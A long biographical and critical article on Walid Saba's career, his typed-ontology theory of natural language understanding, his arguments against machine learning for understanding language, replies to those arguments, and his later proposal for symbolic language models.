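# Walid Saba: career, writing and views on language understanding by machines

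## Training, university posts and industry work, to 2022

Walid Saba is a computer scientist who works on natural language understanding (NLU), which he defines strictly as recovering the one thought a speaker meant to convey. He distinguishes it from natural language processing (NLP), which is any handling of text by computer, such as search, tagging or summarising. People cite him mostly as a critic of large language models, the neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of it. He holds that these systems do not understand language. The hosts of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in their notes to the episode *#68 DR. WALID SABA 2.0*, called him "perhaps the most outspoken critic" of this approach to language understanding. He also has his own theory of how a machine could understand a sentence, which predates the models he criticises.

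Saba joined a long-running dispute in artificial intelligence between symbolic and subsymbolic methods. Symbolic AI works with explicit symbols, rules and logic that a person can read. For example, a program might hold the statement that every car is a vehicle and reason from it. Subsymbolic AI, which includes neural networks, spreads its knowledge over many numerical weights, so a person can't find such a statement in it. Symbolic methods dominated work on language for about three decades. In the early 1990s the field turned to statistics, looking for patterns in large collections of text, and neural networks later took over that role. In his 2021 essay for The Gradient, *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, Saba attributed the turn to the failure of logical methods to produce systems that scaled and to engineers' desire for something that worked on simple tasks.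 He quoted Kenneth Church, a pioneer of the statistical methods, who thought it "better to do something simple than nothing at all".

Saba trained in the older tradition while it was losing influence, but he has not defended all of it. In *Commonsense Knowledge, Ontology and Ordinary Language* (2008), he called both camps partly misguided. He argued that counting words could not explain how sentences build their meaning out of parts, and that the people who built large knowledge bases by hand had treated the job as engineering, without a sound linguistic basis.

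### Studies and posts

Most of the information about Saba's jobs comes from short biographies attached to his own papers and essays. These rarely give dates and do not all list the same employers, so there are gaps in his job history.

Saba took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Windsor, in Ontario, in 1991. His thesis, *The use of world knowledge in resolving semantic ambiguities*, dealt with ambiguous sentences that people resolve using common knowledge, for instance by working out whom a pronoun refers to. He proposed extending the semantics of Richard Montague, a logician who had treated English as a formal language, so that it could draw on such knowledge.

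*Towards a Cognitively Plausible Model for Quantification*, a short 1995 paper on the problem that became the subject of his doctorate, lists Saba at both AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey and the School of Computer Science at Carleton University in Ottawa. The sentences "Every student in CS404 received a grade" and "Every student in CS404 received a course outline" have the same grammar, yet readers understand that there are many grades and a single outline. Linguists call this quantifier scope, the question of whether "every" governs "a" or the other way round. Saba argued that readers infer the answer from what they know. A grade is a feature of a student, so each student has one, whereas an outline is a feature of a course, and the sentence concerns only one course.

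In the same paper, Saba also considered why people take "Cubans prefer rum over vodka" as a claim about most Cubans but "students in CS404 work in groups" as a claim about all the students. He proposed that a reader checks the whole set if time and memory allow. Otherwise, the reader accepts the sentence when the favourable cases in memory sufficiently outnumber the unfavourable ones and prior belief is strong enough. This rule is surprisingly statistical, given that Saba later became known for opposing statistics in semantics.

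In *A Pragmatic Treatment of Quantification in Natural Language*, Saba and Corriveau (1997) argued the point about scope again with two sentences, one in which John advertises a restaurant on every street and one in which he visits a restaurant on every street. One restaurant can be advertised on every street, but it cannot be located on every street. Saba received his doctorate in 1999. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Walid S. Saba* lists his dissertation as *An Inferencing Strategy for Resolving Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* and his adviser as Jean-Pierre Corriveau.

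Saba taught computer science at the University of Windsor and the American University of Beirut, according to the biography in his 2008 paper. His biography in The Gradient lists seven years in academia. Neither gives dates. The 2008 biography also lists more than nine years as a consulting software engineer at places including AT&T Bell Laboratories, the insurer MetLife and the software company Cognos. Only the Gradient biography mentions IBM. What he built for any of these companies is unknown.

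*A Note on Ontology and Ordinary Language*, dated April 2007, lists Saba's affiliation as the American Institutes for Research, a research organisation in Washington. His title there in 2008 was principal software engineer. His biographies do not describe the software he wrote there, and his papers with that affiliation are theoretical.

Saba next held posts at two companies that sold language technology. The biography below *NL Is Not NLP++*, his blog post for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, lists him as co-founder and former chief technology officer of Klangoo and as principal AI scientist at Astound.ai. Klangoo is a Lebanese company, according to *Klangoo*, a page by MEVP, one of its investors. Its product for online publishers, Magnet, extracts the key topics of an article, finds related ones and recommends further reading to each visitor. Klangoo advertises an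 engine that needs no training in *Artificial Thinking for Real People*, and in *Advanced Natural Language Processing (NLP) API to build your Solutions* it calls the service rule-based and says that improving it only takes a change to the rules. This is symbolic AI, but the pages are later marketing and do not establish how much of the engine was Saba's work. By the distinction he drew in 2021, topic extraction is language processing, and a program can do it without understanding anything.

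At Astound, Saba worked on conversational agents, programs that hold a dialogue with a user. In a press release, Astound (2018) said it used machine learning and natural language processing to automate service and support, and it listed McDonald's and adidas among its customers. Its new product answered employees' questions in Slack, a workplace chat program. Saba has long granted that machine learning suits narrower tasks, so he could consistently work for a company that sold it while criticizing it as a way to understand language.

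By November 2020 he was publishing papers under the affiliation ONTOLOGIK.AI, and the 2021 biography lists him as its founder and principal NLU scientist. Neither the November 2020 paper nor the biography mentions a product. His last post before returning to a university was at Sorcero, where he was a senior scientist when he recorded his Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode. The episode's reading list includes papers from early 2022, so he recorded it then or later.

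### A semantics built on types

Most of Saba's papers from 2006 on are versions of one idea. Saba (2006), in *Ontology, Types and Semantics*, took it from a 1985 remark by the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs, who wrote that semantics would become nearly trivial if one could assume a theory of the world with the same shape as the way people talk about it. Saba set out to supply that theory. He thought logical semantics had stalled because its symbols carried no information about what sort of thing they stood for. Such a system has no way to look up what speakers leave unsaid because they expect the listener to know it, a habit he calls the missing text phenomenon.

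Saba's remedy was to build an ontology into the logic, an account of what kinds of things there are and how they are related. The ontology is "strongly typed" in the programmer's sense. Every variable has a type and every operation accepts only certain types, so adding 3 to a list of names is an error. To decide what the types are, Saba borrowed a test from the philosopher Fred Sommers. Two things belong to the same type if exactly the same predicates make sense when applied to them, whether or not they are true of them. An old cat and a black cat therefore belong to the same type, but a cat and a prime number do not.

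The types form a tree. A car is a vehicle and a vehicle is a physical object, which Saba writes Car ⊑ Vehicle ⊑ Physical. A type accepts every predicate that its ancestors accept and some more besides: a car can be heavy because physical objects can, but only a car is something one drives. (In his 2008 paper Saba defines a subtype as having fewer predicates than its parent. His own examples require the reverse.)

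Saba regards the separation of ontological from logical concepts as his own correction to formal semantics. He set it out at length in a journal article, *Language, logic and ontology* (2007), and again in *Language and its Commonsense* (Saba, 2020). Ontological concepts, such as Human, Cat or Event, are types. Logical concepts, such as "old", "articulate", "thief" or "drive", are properties of things that have a type, or relations between them. Textbook logic treats both as predicates of the same kind, so it renders "an adorable cat" as something that is a cat and is adorable. Saba instead writes (∃x :: Cat)(adorable(x)), meaning that some x of type Cat is adorable. The difference matters most with nouns for roles. His ontology has no type for teachers, only humans, some of whom are the agents of a teaching activity. In "John is an excellent teacher", "excellent" can therefore describe the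 teaching, and the sentence does not have to mean that John is excellent in general.

A sentence often assigns one thing two types, one from its noun and another from its verb or adjective. Saba reconciles them by an operation called type unification. For types S and T:

- if one is a subtype of the other, the thing keeps the more specific type;
- if neither is, but some salient relation links things of type S to things of type T, the interpretation keeps both types, adds a second thing and joins the two by that relation;
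- if no such relation exists, the unification fails and that reading drops out.

"Sheba is a thief" needs only the first rule. A name can belong to any Thing, "thief" applies to humans, and humans are things, so Sheba is human. The second rule handles more interesting cases, such as a waiter telling a bartender that the corner table wants another beer. Saba explains this sentence in words and works through a similar one, "the omelet wants a beer", in symbols. The same steps apply to the table sentence as follows.

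1. The subject of "wants" must be a Human, and its object can be any Thing. The first translation therefore has a table t that is also, as the subject of the wanting, supposed to be human:

   (∃t :: Table)(∃b :: Beer)(∃e :: Event)(wanting(e) ∧ subject(e, t :: Human) ∧ object(e, b :: Thing))

2. The beer causes no trouble. Beer is a subtype of Thing, so b remains a Beer.
3. The table does. Table is not a subtype of Human, nor Human of Table.
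4. The procedure now looks for the most salient relation between a human and a table, which Saba takes to be sitting at it. This relation needs someone to do the sitting, so a person p enters the formula.
5. The person takes over as the subject of the wanting:

   (∃t :: Table)(∃p :: Human)(∃b :: Beer)(∃e :: Event)(sittingAt(p, t) ∧ wanting(e) ∧ subject(e, p) ∧ object(e, b))

In English, the formulas mean that a person sitting at the table wants a beer. They leave out "corner", which only identifies the table, and "another", which implies an earlier round.

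Saba applied the same method to problems that linguists had treated separately. In "Jon cancelled the party", the object of "cancelled" must be an event, so the political sense of "party" fails to unify and only the festive one remains. With "promoted" as the verb, the method correctly allows both senses. "John painted an elephant" does not imply that any elephant exists, and Saba accounts for this by treating what is painted as a representation of an elephant. In "John read the book and then he burned it", "book" refers to both the content read and the object burned, which linguists call copredication. Nicholas Asher and James Pustejovsky had given "book" a compound type that holds both senses. Saba objected that nobody can list in advance every way of using the word. He treats the book as a single physical object, which John burns, and uses the mismatch with "read" to introduce its unstated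 content, much as he used "wants" to introduce the person at the table.

Both of his later biographies mention a prize-winning paper given in Germany in 2008, but neither gives its title. The blog biography names the conference as KI-2008, the annual German conference on artificial intelligence. The paper in the proceedings from Kaiserslautern is *Concerning Olga, the Beautiful Little Street Dancer* (2008), on adjectives. "Olga is a beautiful dancer" can mean that Olga is beautiful or that her dancing is. Following the linguist Richard Larson, Saba treats a dancer as the agent of a dancing activity, so the adjective can describe either the agent or the activity. Both readings are possible because "beautiful" applies to any entity. "Olga is an elderly teacher" has only one reading because "elderly" applies only to humans.

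Larson's account did not explain why "beautiful" loses its second reading in "Olga is a beautiful young street dancer". Saba's explanation again comes from programming, where one can always treat a specific type as a more general one but not the reverse. "Young" applies to physical things, which a dance is not, so it must describe Olga, and "beautiful" can then describe only her. He derives the order of adjectives from the same principle. "A beautiful red car" sounds natural because one can go from a physical object up to an entity, while "a red beautiful car" requires the downward step. The rule covers adjectives of different generality but not "a large red car". In his own papers "large" and "red" both apply to physical objects, so the rule permits either order, but English speakers prefer one.

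The boldest application, in the 2020 paper, is to a puzzle from the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel observed that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are not ravens", so a white shoe, which fits the second sentence, should count as evidence for the first. Saba makes Raven a type and "black" a predicate. In his derivation, the second sentence is also only about ravens, so the shoe no longer counts as evidence. But the derivation narrows physical objects down to ravens merely because the word "raven" occurs, even though it is negated. Applied to "this shoe is not a raven", the same step would try to fit a shoe into the type Raven, even though the sentence is plainly true.

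A more practical worry is how to identify the most salient relation, on which the corner table example depends. People sit at tables, but they also make, buy, wipe and carry them. Saba raised this difficulty himself in 2008 about sandwiches, which people sell and hold as well as eat. He later proposed that the most salient relation is the one tied to the most specific type. For example, people make cars as artifacts and ride them as vehicles, but drive them as cars. This seems to give the wrong answer for tables. People also sit at desks and pianos, whereas "laying", in the sense of putting out plates and cutlery, is specific to tables, and the person who lays the corner table is not the one who wants the beer. A program also has to decide when to search for a relation at all. In "Olga is a recreational dancer", Saba lets the match between a human and a kind of dancing fail because the sentence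 already makes sense without a search. That is reasonable, but it means a program has to compare whole interpretations before it knows which of the three rules to apply.

### The ontology that remains to be built

The main objection to the programme is that all these derivations assume an ontology which nobody has built at scale. Saba chose the types in his examples to suit the sentences, and readers have to trust that one tree would work for all of English. Cyc, the best-known attempt to write common sense down by hand, is a discouraging precedent, and Saba cites it when he grants that dissatisfaction with such knowledge bases was partly justified. He thinks its builders invented their categories when they needed to discover them in the way people use language.

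For the 2007 journal article, Saba drew up a small fragment by hand, considering whether each of about 1,000 adjectives and verbs applied to each of about 1,000 nouns, roughly a million pairs in all. He planned to automate the process with a large collection of text, and described the project as "work in progress, more so than a final result".

Saba answers the objection by saying that common sense is smaller than people suppose. *Plausible Reasoning and the Resolution of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (Saba and Corriveau, 2001) questioned the belief that commonsense inference needs a vast store of background knowledge. In 2007 Saba argued that because children master spoken language very young, they must already have all the commonsense knowledge it requires; he joked in a footnote that people may learn everything they need in kindergarten. By 2020 he was defining commonsense knowledge as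 what a four-year-old has. He was still making the point when he talked to the businessman Amjad Hussain on Algo's *#14*, in a section headed "Common knowledge is not as complex as we think".

The argument from children does rule out the need for a good deal of knowledge, since a child can follow a conversation without knowing any law or chemistry. It is much weaker as an estimate of how much knowledge is still needed. A four-year-old has spent four years watching and handling things, and what the child has learned could still be long when written down. Saba has conceded part of this. In the 2007 article he allowed that some tasks clearly require vast background knowledge, and gave as an example "John shot a policeman. He immediately fell down", where the reader has to know who usually falls when one person shoots another. He returned to the programme in *Logical Semantics and Commonsense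 Knowledge* (2018) and once more in 2020. At the end of the 2020 paper, thirteen years after the hand-made fragment, he listed discovering the ontology as the main work still to be done.

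## Public writing and the 2021 case against machine learning

Besides writing papers on typed semantics, Saba has argued against machine learning in places where people who build language software would read him. He runs the Medium publication ONTOLOGIK and posts on X as @wsaba. His Medium pieces include *AI Cannot Ignore Symbolic Logic, and Here's Why* and one on compound nouns, both of which Machine Learning Street Talk put on a reading list. His tone is combative; on the blog of the *Communications of the ACM*, he compared language engineers who have never heard of Frege or Montague to physicists who have never heard of Newton.

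Saba first appeared on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2020, in an episode of more than two hours called *NLP is not NLU and GPT-3*. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's newest language model. He has returned at least six times, including for a panel discussion, an episode on OpenAI's programming model Codex and the long interview of March 2022.

Saba made his case most fully in *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, an essay published in The Gradient on 7 August 2021 and a runner-up for the magazine's first Gradient Prize. Little of the essay was new. *Time To Put An End To BERTology* (Saba, 2021), published in May on the site of the talent company Experfy, had made the same three arguments and ended each with the words "End of proof". Saba uses "BERTology", after Google's language model BERT, to mean all data-driven work on language. He holds that any one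 of the three arguments is enough to end that work.

### One thought and the missing text

The essay in The Gradient starts from the difference between NLP and NLU. Summarising, tagging and topic extraction tolerate approximate results, Saba argues, because there is no objective way to prefer one summary to another. A question to a database is different. Suppose a user asks for a retired BBC reporter who was based in an East European country during the Cold War. To find the right people, a program has to:

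- take "retired BBC reporter" to mean someone who reported for the BBC and has since retired;
- attach "during the Cold War" to "was based", although "with membership in the Warsaw Pact", in the same position, would describe the country;
- look for any such reporter in any such country, and not for one particular reporter.

A mistake at any step can produce the wrong list. Saba concludes that machine learning is the wrong tool, because understanding has to be absolutely correct and machine learning rests on a standard called "probably approximately correct" learning.

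This misreads the standard. "Approximately" means that the learned rule seldom errs, and "probably" means that a training sample will usually yield such a rule. Each answer is still right or wrong. Saba's list of approximate tasks includes named-entity recognition, which is finding the names of people and places in a text, and a program can get a name wrong. The BBC query shows that some tasks leave much less room for error than summarising, but not that a statistical method can't do them.

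Saba thinks language is hard to understand because speakers leave out what they assume listeners already know, which he calls the missing text phenomenon. He thinks that over some 200,000 years people settled on a balance between stating everything, which leaves the listener nothing to do, and saying very little, which makes the listener work. He traces most of the classic puzzles of language understanding to this missing text. When a corner table wants a beer, the listener has to supply the person sitting at it. Compound nouns leave out the verb, so the listener has to know that a cheese sandwich contains cheese and a cheese knife cuts it. Saba argues that machines cannot restore the missing text because they lack the knowledge that people share.

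### Learning as compression

Saba calls his first argument a formal proof. Mathematicians have established that learning from data is possible if and only if the data can be compressed. Saba argues that understanding language instead requires uncompressing, because the listener has to recover the missing text. He concludes that machine learning and language understanding are "contradictory".

His main authority is a 2019 paper, "Learnability can be undecidable", which he places in *Nature* but which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, the preprint of that work, considered a learner that sees a random sample from an unknown probability distribution. From a fixed family of sets, the learner must pick one that captures nearly as much of the probability as any set in the family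 can. For families in which some member always contains any two others, they proved that a learner can do this exactly when a certain kind of compression exists. They explained the compression as a game:

1. Alice receives a finite set S of points from a domain X.
2. She sends Bob some of the points in S.
3. From those points alone, Bob must name a finite set that contains all of S.

The question is whether Alice can keep her messages below a fixed size, however large S is. If X is the whole numbers from 0 up, one point is enough, because Alice can send the largest number in S and Bob can name every number up to it. In general, messages of at most k points suffice exactly when |X| < ℵₖ, where ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on are the infinite sizes in increasing order. For finite sets of real numbers between 0 and 1, learning is therefore possible exactly when 2^ℵ₀ < ℵ_ω, that is, when the number of reals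 is smaller than the first size above all the ℵₖ. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, can neither prove nor refute this, which is what "undecidable" means here.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that the case may not arise in practice, and a later commentary, *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (2019), called the result perhaps less disheartening than it first appears. Mathematicians have since found more learning problems of this kind. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) lists several and adds another, though neither the original problem nor these later ones are about language.

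Saba is right that learning and compression are linked, but he uses "compression" in two different senses. In the theorem, a learner keeps a few of its examples and uses them to rebuild a set that covers the rest, whereas a speaker in conversation omits what the listener already knows. The theorem also involves uncompressing, because a compression scheme requires what Ben-David and colleagues call "the decompression or the reconstruction function".

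Even in the everyday sense of the words there is no contradiction, because the two things happen at different times. A listener fills the gaps in a sentence with knowledge acquired earlier, and a model could do the same with whatever it retained from training. New Savanna's blog post *An interesting formal argument on why machine learning will never be able* (2021) made this reply two days after the essay appeared, though the blogger was sympathetic to Saba. One text in a very large collection may state what another leaves out, but this does not show that a model holds the information in a usable form. The blogger had tried GPT-3 on a Jerry Seinfeld routine, and it supplied relevant facts that the routine left out, along with some hilarious mistakes.

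Saba's answer to this is that everyone leaves out the same facts, which would then be missing from the whole collection. That seems too strong. Few people write down that an object that does not fit into a container is probably too large for it, but they do complain about small suitcases and give advice on packing, and such remarks follow from the rule. Saba's belief that common sense is a small body of facts also weakens his argument, because a few facts that account for a great deal of text are what one would hope to find by compressing it.

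### The trophy and the suitcase

Researchers can test whether text carries enough common knowledge, and Saba's second argument concerns the best-known test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Changing "small" to "big" makes "it" refer to the trophy. The computer scientist Hector Levesque used this pair when he proposed the challenge, which is a collection of such pairs. A program that guesses will get half the answers right.

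Saba argues that opposites such as "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts with equal probability. Two sentences that differ only in these words are therefore statistically equivalent, and no statistical analysis can tell them apart. A purely data-driven system also has no hierarchy of types, so it cannot know that bags, suitcases and briefcases are all containers. To learn the difference from examples, it would have to see each variation separately, and Saba estimates that there are about 40,000,000 of them.

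He had first made the argument against two researchers at Google. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had language models compute how probable the rest of the sentence then was:

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase)

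The method chooses the candidate with the higher probability. With 14 models combined, it got 63.7% of 273 schemas right, against a previous best of 52.8%. Saba's commentary, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), gave the accuracy as 70%, which was the method's score on a separate, easier set of 60 pronoun problems.

Saba objected that these probabilities would hardly change if "because" were replaced with "although", or "doesn't" with "does", even though each change alters what "it" refers to. He did not compute any of the probabilities. In the Experfy post he added that data-driven methods have to discard such function words. Older programs for search and topic-finding often discarded them, but a language model predicts every word, including "because".

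Trinh and Le had measured something close to what he denied. They compared the probability of each word under the right candidate with its probability under the wrong one. In the trophy sentence, "big" did most to decide the answer, and when they changed it to "small", the answer switched to the suitcase. When the deciding word came after the pronoun, it was among the two most influential words in 97 of 133 questions. "Small" and "big" may be equally common overall, but a language model computes each word's probability after a given context, and those probabilities differ. Still, the method failed on more than a third of such questions, so Saba had reason to be unimpressed in 2018.

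The scores then rose quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. People score around 95%. Saba's essay came out 21 months after the 90.1% result and does not mention it.

The essay also does not show how Saba arrived at 40 million. Even if the figure is correct, 40 million sentences of 13 words contain only about 520 million words, roughly a thousandth of the half trillion on which, as Kocijan and colleagues note, developers had trained a large model. This is one sentence pattern among a great many, though, and the training text probably did not hold millions of variants of it. The models must have applied something they learned about one container to others. Saba's comparison with children is stronger, since a child learns to understand such sentences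 from far less language than any of these models needed.

Kocijan and colleagues, including Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original schemas, concluded that a program can solve them without being able to reason reliably about everyday things. Simple word association is enough to solve 37 of the 273. For example, a program can choose a roof over a fallen tree as the thing to be repaired because roofs are repaired more often. Some of the schemas have also leaked into training data, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) cites an estimate of up to 30%.

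Results on newer tests are mixed. On WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowdworkers, people score 94% and GPT-4 scored 87.5%. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the WinoGrande sentences so that the word to be filled in came last. Accuracy fell from 78% to 70% for the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models and from 69% to 58% for the smallest. The rewording also changed which words the researchers scored, which may explain part of the drop.

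Porada compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Maverick, a smaller system trained specifically to work out which expressions refer to the same thing. Llama scored higher on the original schemas (82% to 71%) and lower on pronouns from English exam passages (88% to 94%). In earlier experiments, Porada had also found that language models judged events inconsistently as the things involved became more general or more specific, which gives some support to Saba's complaint about types. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and those of 2026 are much stronger, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

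Saba's best example is of a kind that the challenge excludes. Dave wants to be a guitarist because he thinks "it is a great sounding instrument", where "it" is the guitar, which the sentence never mentions. Saba used nearly the same sentence to open *On the Winograd Schema* (2018), and in the commentary he concluded that no data-driven method could resolve it, because the necessary probabilities are undefined. Kocijan and colleagues agree that the schemas leave such cases out, and give the example "I hiked for an hour and it tired me out". But the probabilities are undefined only for a program that considers only nouns in the sentence. A program can substitute "the guitar" and compute the probability as before, and a chatbot that answers in its own words doesn't choose from a list of candidates.

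### Extension and intension

The third argument comes from logic. The extension of an expression is what it refers to, and its intension is the concept through which it refers. "16" and "SQRT(256)" have the same extension, but if Mary taught her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, she did not necessarily teach him that 7 + 9 = SQRT(256), since he may never have heard of square roots. In Saba's other example, a student wonders whether Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander the Great. He was, but replacing "the tutor of Alexander the Great" with "Aristotle" would have the student wondering whether Aristotle was Aristotle. Saba argues that because neural networks operate only on numbers arranged in vectors and tensors, they capture extension alone and cannot model sentences in which the difference matters.

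The examples are sound, and logicians have worked on such cases for more than a century. The argument goes wrong when Saba applies them to neural networks. A language model receives "16" and "SQRT(256)" as different strings of characters and turns them into different vectors. It has no built-in step that works out the common value and discards the rest. Saba infers that a network represents only an expression's value from the fact that it represents the expression with numbers, but every computer stores text as numbers, including the formulas of a symbolic program. The results of Gevers and colleagues are also a problem for his argument. If anything, the models they tested were too sensitive to wording. They did worse when a sentence was reworded without changing its meaning, which should not happen with a system that registers only extension.

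Saba explained his reasoning more fully in the Experfy post. He wrote that a network loses the original structure when it combines several vectors into one, just as the number 10 could have come from 2 × 5 or from 8 + 1 + 1. He blamed the same loss for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. He is right about single numbers, but a vector with thousands of entries can preserve far more distinctions, and the networks behind large language models keep a separate vector for each word or piece of a word instead of combining the whole sentence into one.

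Even if a system has different vectors for "16" and "SQRT(256)", understanding also requires it to work out that the second can replace the first in a statement about arithmetic but not in a statement about what Mary taught. Saba offered his examples as proof that networks cannot do this, but they are more useful as questions for testing whether a network can.

### Language models as lookup tables

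Saba repeated his objection on the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast in March 2022. The episode notes compare using large language models for understanding to "memorising infinity with a large hashtable". A hash table stores answers that a program looks up by key. Language has infinitely many sentences, so no table could hold an entry for each. One segment of the episode describes a basic type of neural network as a locality-sensitive hash table, which groups similar inputs together.

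The comparison is partly right. Many simple networks divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a fixed linear formula within each, so finding the region resembles a lookup. But the formula then computes a result from the particular input, so the network can respond to inputs that were never in its training data, whereas a plain table can return only what was stored. Gevers and colleagues found that memorisation had very little effect on WinoGrande scores. A finite system can also handle infinitely many cases. A finite procedure for addition covers infinitely many sums, and Saba's own semantic rules would have to cover infinitely many sentences in the same way. It is less clear how far training produces general procedures of this kind rather than a very large stock of local patterns. The drop in accuracy on reworded sentences suggests that the models of 2024 still relied partly on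 such patterns.

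## Northeastern and the proposal for symbolic language models, from 2023

Saba was still at Sorcero in March 2022, but by 13 June 2023, when Lynch (2023) profiled him in *EAI Researcher*, he was a senior research scientist at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. A blog post of his that seems to date from September 2022 carries a Northeastern biography, but the same biography appears under his 2024 posts, so the magazine that published the post may have added it later.

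The Institute for Experiential AI defines "experiential AI" as AI with a human in the loop. It works with companies on practical problems in fields such as health and climate, and uses what it learns to choose its research. Saba's published work from his time there is theoretical, covering knowledge graphs, the explainability of neural networks, and a proposal for symbolic language models.

It is unclear whether he still holds the post in 2026. The latest evidence that he held it is the biography under *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post from about September 2024. The Institute for Experiential AI's *Our People* page did not list him in May 2026, but it lists no research scientists. His latest known paper is also from 2024.

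### A change of mind

In 2021 Saba argued that no machine could learn the knowledge listeners share from text, because text leaves it out. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made this hard to maintain. In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, Saba (2023) wrote that large language models had mastered syntax and "quite a bit of semantics too", and had also uncovered a good deal of commonsense knowledge, because everyday language encodes it. He thereby gave up the main premise of his argument from compression, and that argument does not appear in his papers on language models from 2023.

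He was just as generous on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The podcast's notes announce his "change of heart" about language models and about sceptics like Gary Marcus. Saba said that Montague, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and a thousand bright engineers could not have built by hand the competence that these models got from text alone.

He also came to disagree with two well-known philosophical objections to machine understanding. Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers would never know what is relevant in a situation, and Saba replied that GPT-4 plainly gives relevant answers. John Searle had imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for characters the person does not understand. Saba now thought this argument "somewhat irrelevant", because a system that masters syntax also picks up much of the meaning embedded in it.

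But Saba credited the models' bottom-up method, not the neural network. The models had started from a vast record of how people use words, whereas earlier researchers had started from a theory and worked down. His list of failed theories includes Noam Chomsky's innate universal grammar and Montague's formal semantics, the starting point of his own master's thesis. He told Lynch that nobody knows the general principles of language and thought, "so anybody doing top-down is playing God."

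Lynch groups Saba with Marcus and Chomsky as rationalists, who hold that the mind has a conceptual structure that data alone does not supply, but says his respect for data sets him apart from both. Saba clearly disagrees with Chomsky, since universal grammar is one of the theories Saba blames. He is closer to Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, because he still finds most of the usual faults in these models. Saba told Lynch that the data-driven method is "futile" as a way to discover how people think.

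He also denied that a language model is a theory of language. He cited Stephen Wolfram's observation that these networks have roughly as many weights as their training text has words, and took it as a sign that the networks memorise combinations of words. That ratio no longer held in 2024, when Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or nearly 1,900 for each weight.

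Saba's evidence that the models still fail comes from questions he put to them. *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (Saba, 2023) contains one of the clearer failures. In the example, Sara and John meet on vacation in Paris, and Sara later hopes to relive "those beautiful two weeks". GPT-4 replied that it could not tell how long they had spent there. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (Saba, 2023), a paper for that year's ER conference, tests six kinds of difficult sentence in the same way. Saba printed one reply to each question and gave no count of successes or comparison with people, though he acknowledged elsewhere that the same question can get different replies. He thought every competent speaker would at once take "the loud omelet wants another beer" to mean the customer eating the omelet. GPT-4 replied that the wording might be a mistake, and a person who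 read the sentence without the restaurant context might think so too.

### Reading types off ordinary speech

In 2023, Saba proposed keeping the bottom-up method but replacing the numerical weights with symbols. His goal was the typed ontology he had wanted since 2006. He again relied on Hobbs's idea of a theory structured like ordinary talk and on Sommers's test of what one can sensibly say. For example, "delicious" can sensibly describe an apple or a cake but not a Thursday, so apples and cakes must share a type, perhaps food.

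The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a list of concepts C, at first nouns, and a list of properties P, at first adjectives and verbs.
2. For each property p and concept c, decide whether app(p, c) holds, meaning that one can sensibly say p of c.
3. For each property, collect the concepts it applies to: C_p = {c | app(p, c)}.
4. Compare these sets. Where one lies inside another, the narrower type belongs under the wider one.

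The table below applies four of Saba's adjectives to four nouns.

| | old | heavy | hungry | articulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rumour | yes | no | no | no |
| car | yes | yes | no | no |
| cat | yes | yes | yes | no |
| senator | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each column gives a set, and the sets nest:

C_articulate ⊂ C_hungry ⊂ C_heavy ⊂ C_old

Saba calls the corresponding types human, living, physical and entity. Because "heavy car" and "old car" both make sense, he concludes that a car is a physical object and that a physical object is an entity. The two phrases alone do not show which type is wider. An example like a rumour, which can be old but not heavy, shows that entity is the wider type. The "no" under "hungry" indicates that a car is not a living thing.

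Next, Saba treats each property as an entity and links it to the concept by one of a few basic relations. "Articulate" becomes articulation, a property that humans can have, which he writes as hasProp(articulation, human). "Hungry" becomes hunger, a state that living things can be in. He finds these relations by looking at what "is" does in different sentences. In "Mary is wise", Mary has a property; in "Carlos is ill", Carlos is in a state; and in "Olga is dancing", Olga is the agent of an activity. He calls these relations dimensions of meaning. A book, for instance, can have popularity, be the object of writing, and be the agent of a change, since *Das Kapital* changed many opinions.

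The procedure is less purely bottom-up than Saba suggests, because it relies on the kind of general principles that he says nobody has. It assumes from the start that concepts fall into nested types. The version in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (Saba, 2024) also assumes "a Platonic universe" in which a handful of basic relations can define every concept.

He expects two main gains. The first is explainability, because anyone can read the entry for "book" and understand it, which nobody can do with a single weight in a network. The second is independence from any one language, because illness is the same state whatever word is used for it.

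In *Towards Ontologically Grounded and Language-Agnostic Knowledge Graphs*, Saba (2023) applied the idea to knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities, such as a link from a person to an employer. Search engines and question-answering systems use these graphs, but graphs from different fields or languages are hard to merge. Saba suggested that they would merge more easily if they represented abstract things, such as properties, as entities and kept concepts separate from types. English and French graphs could then both record that Carlos is in the state of illness.

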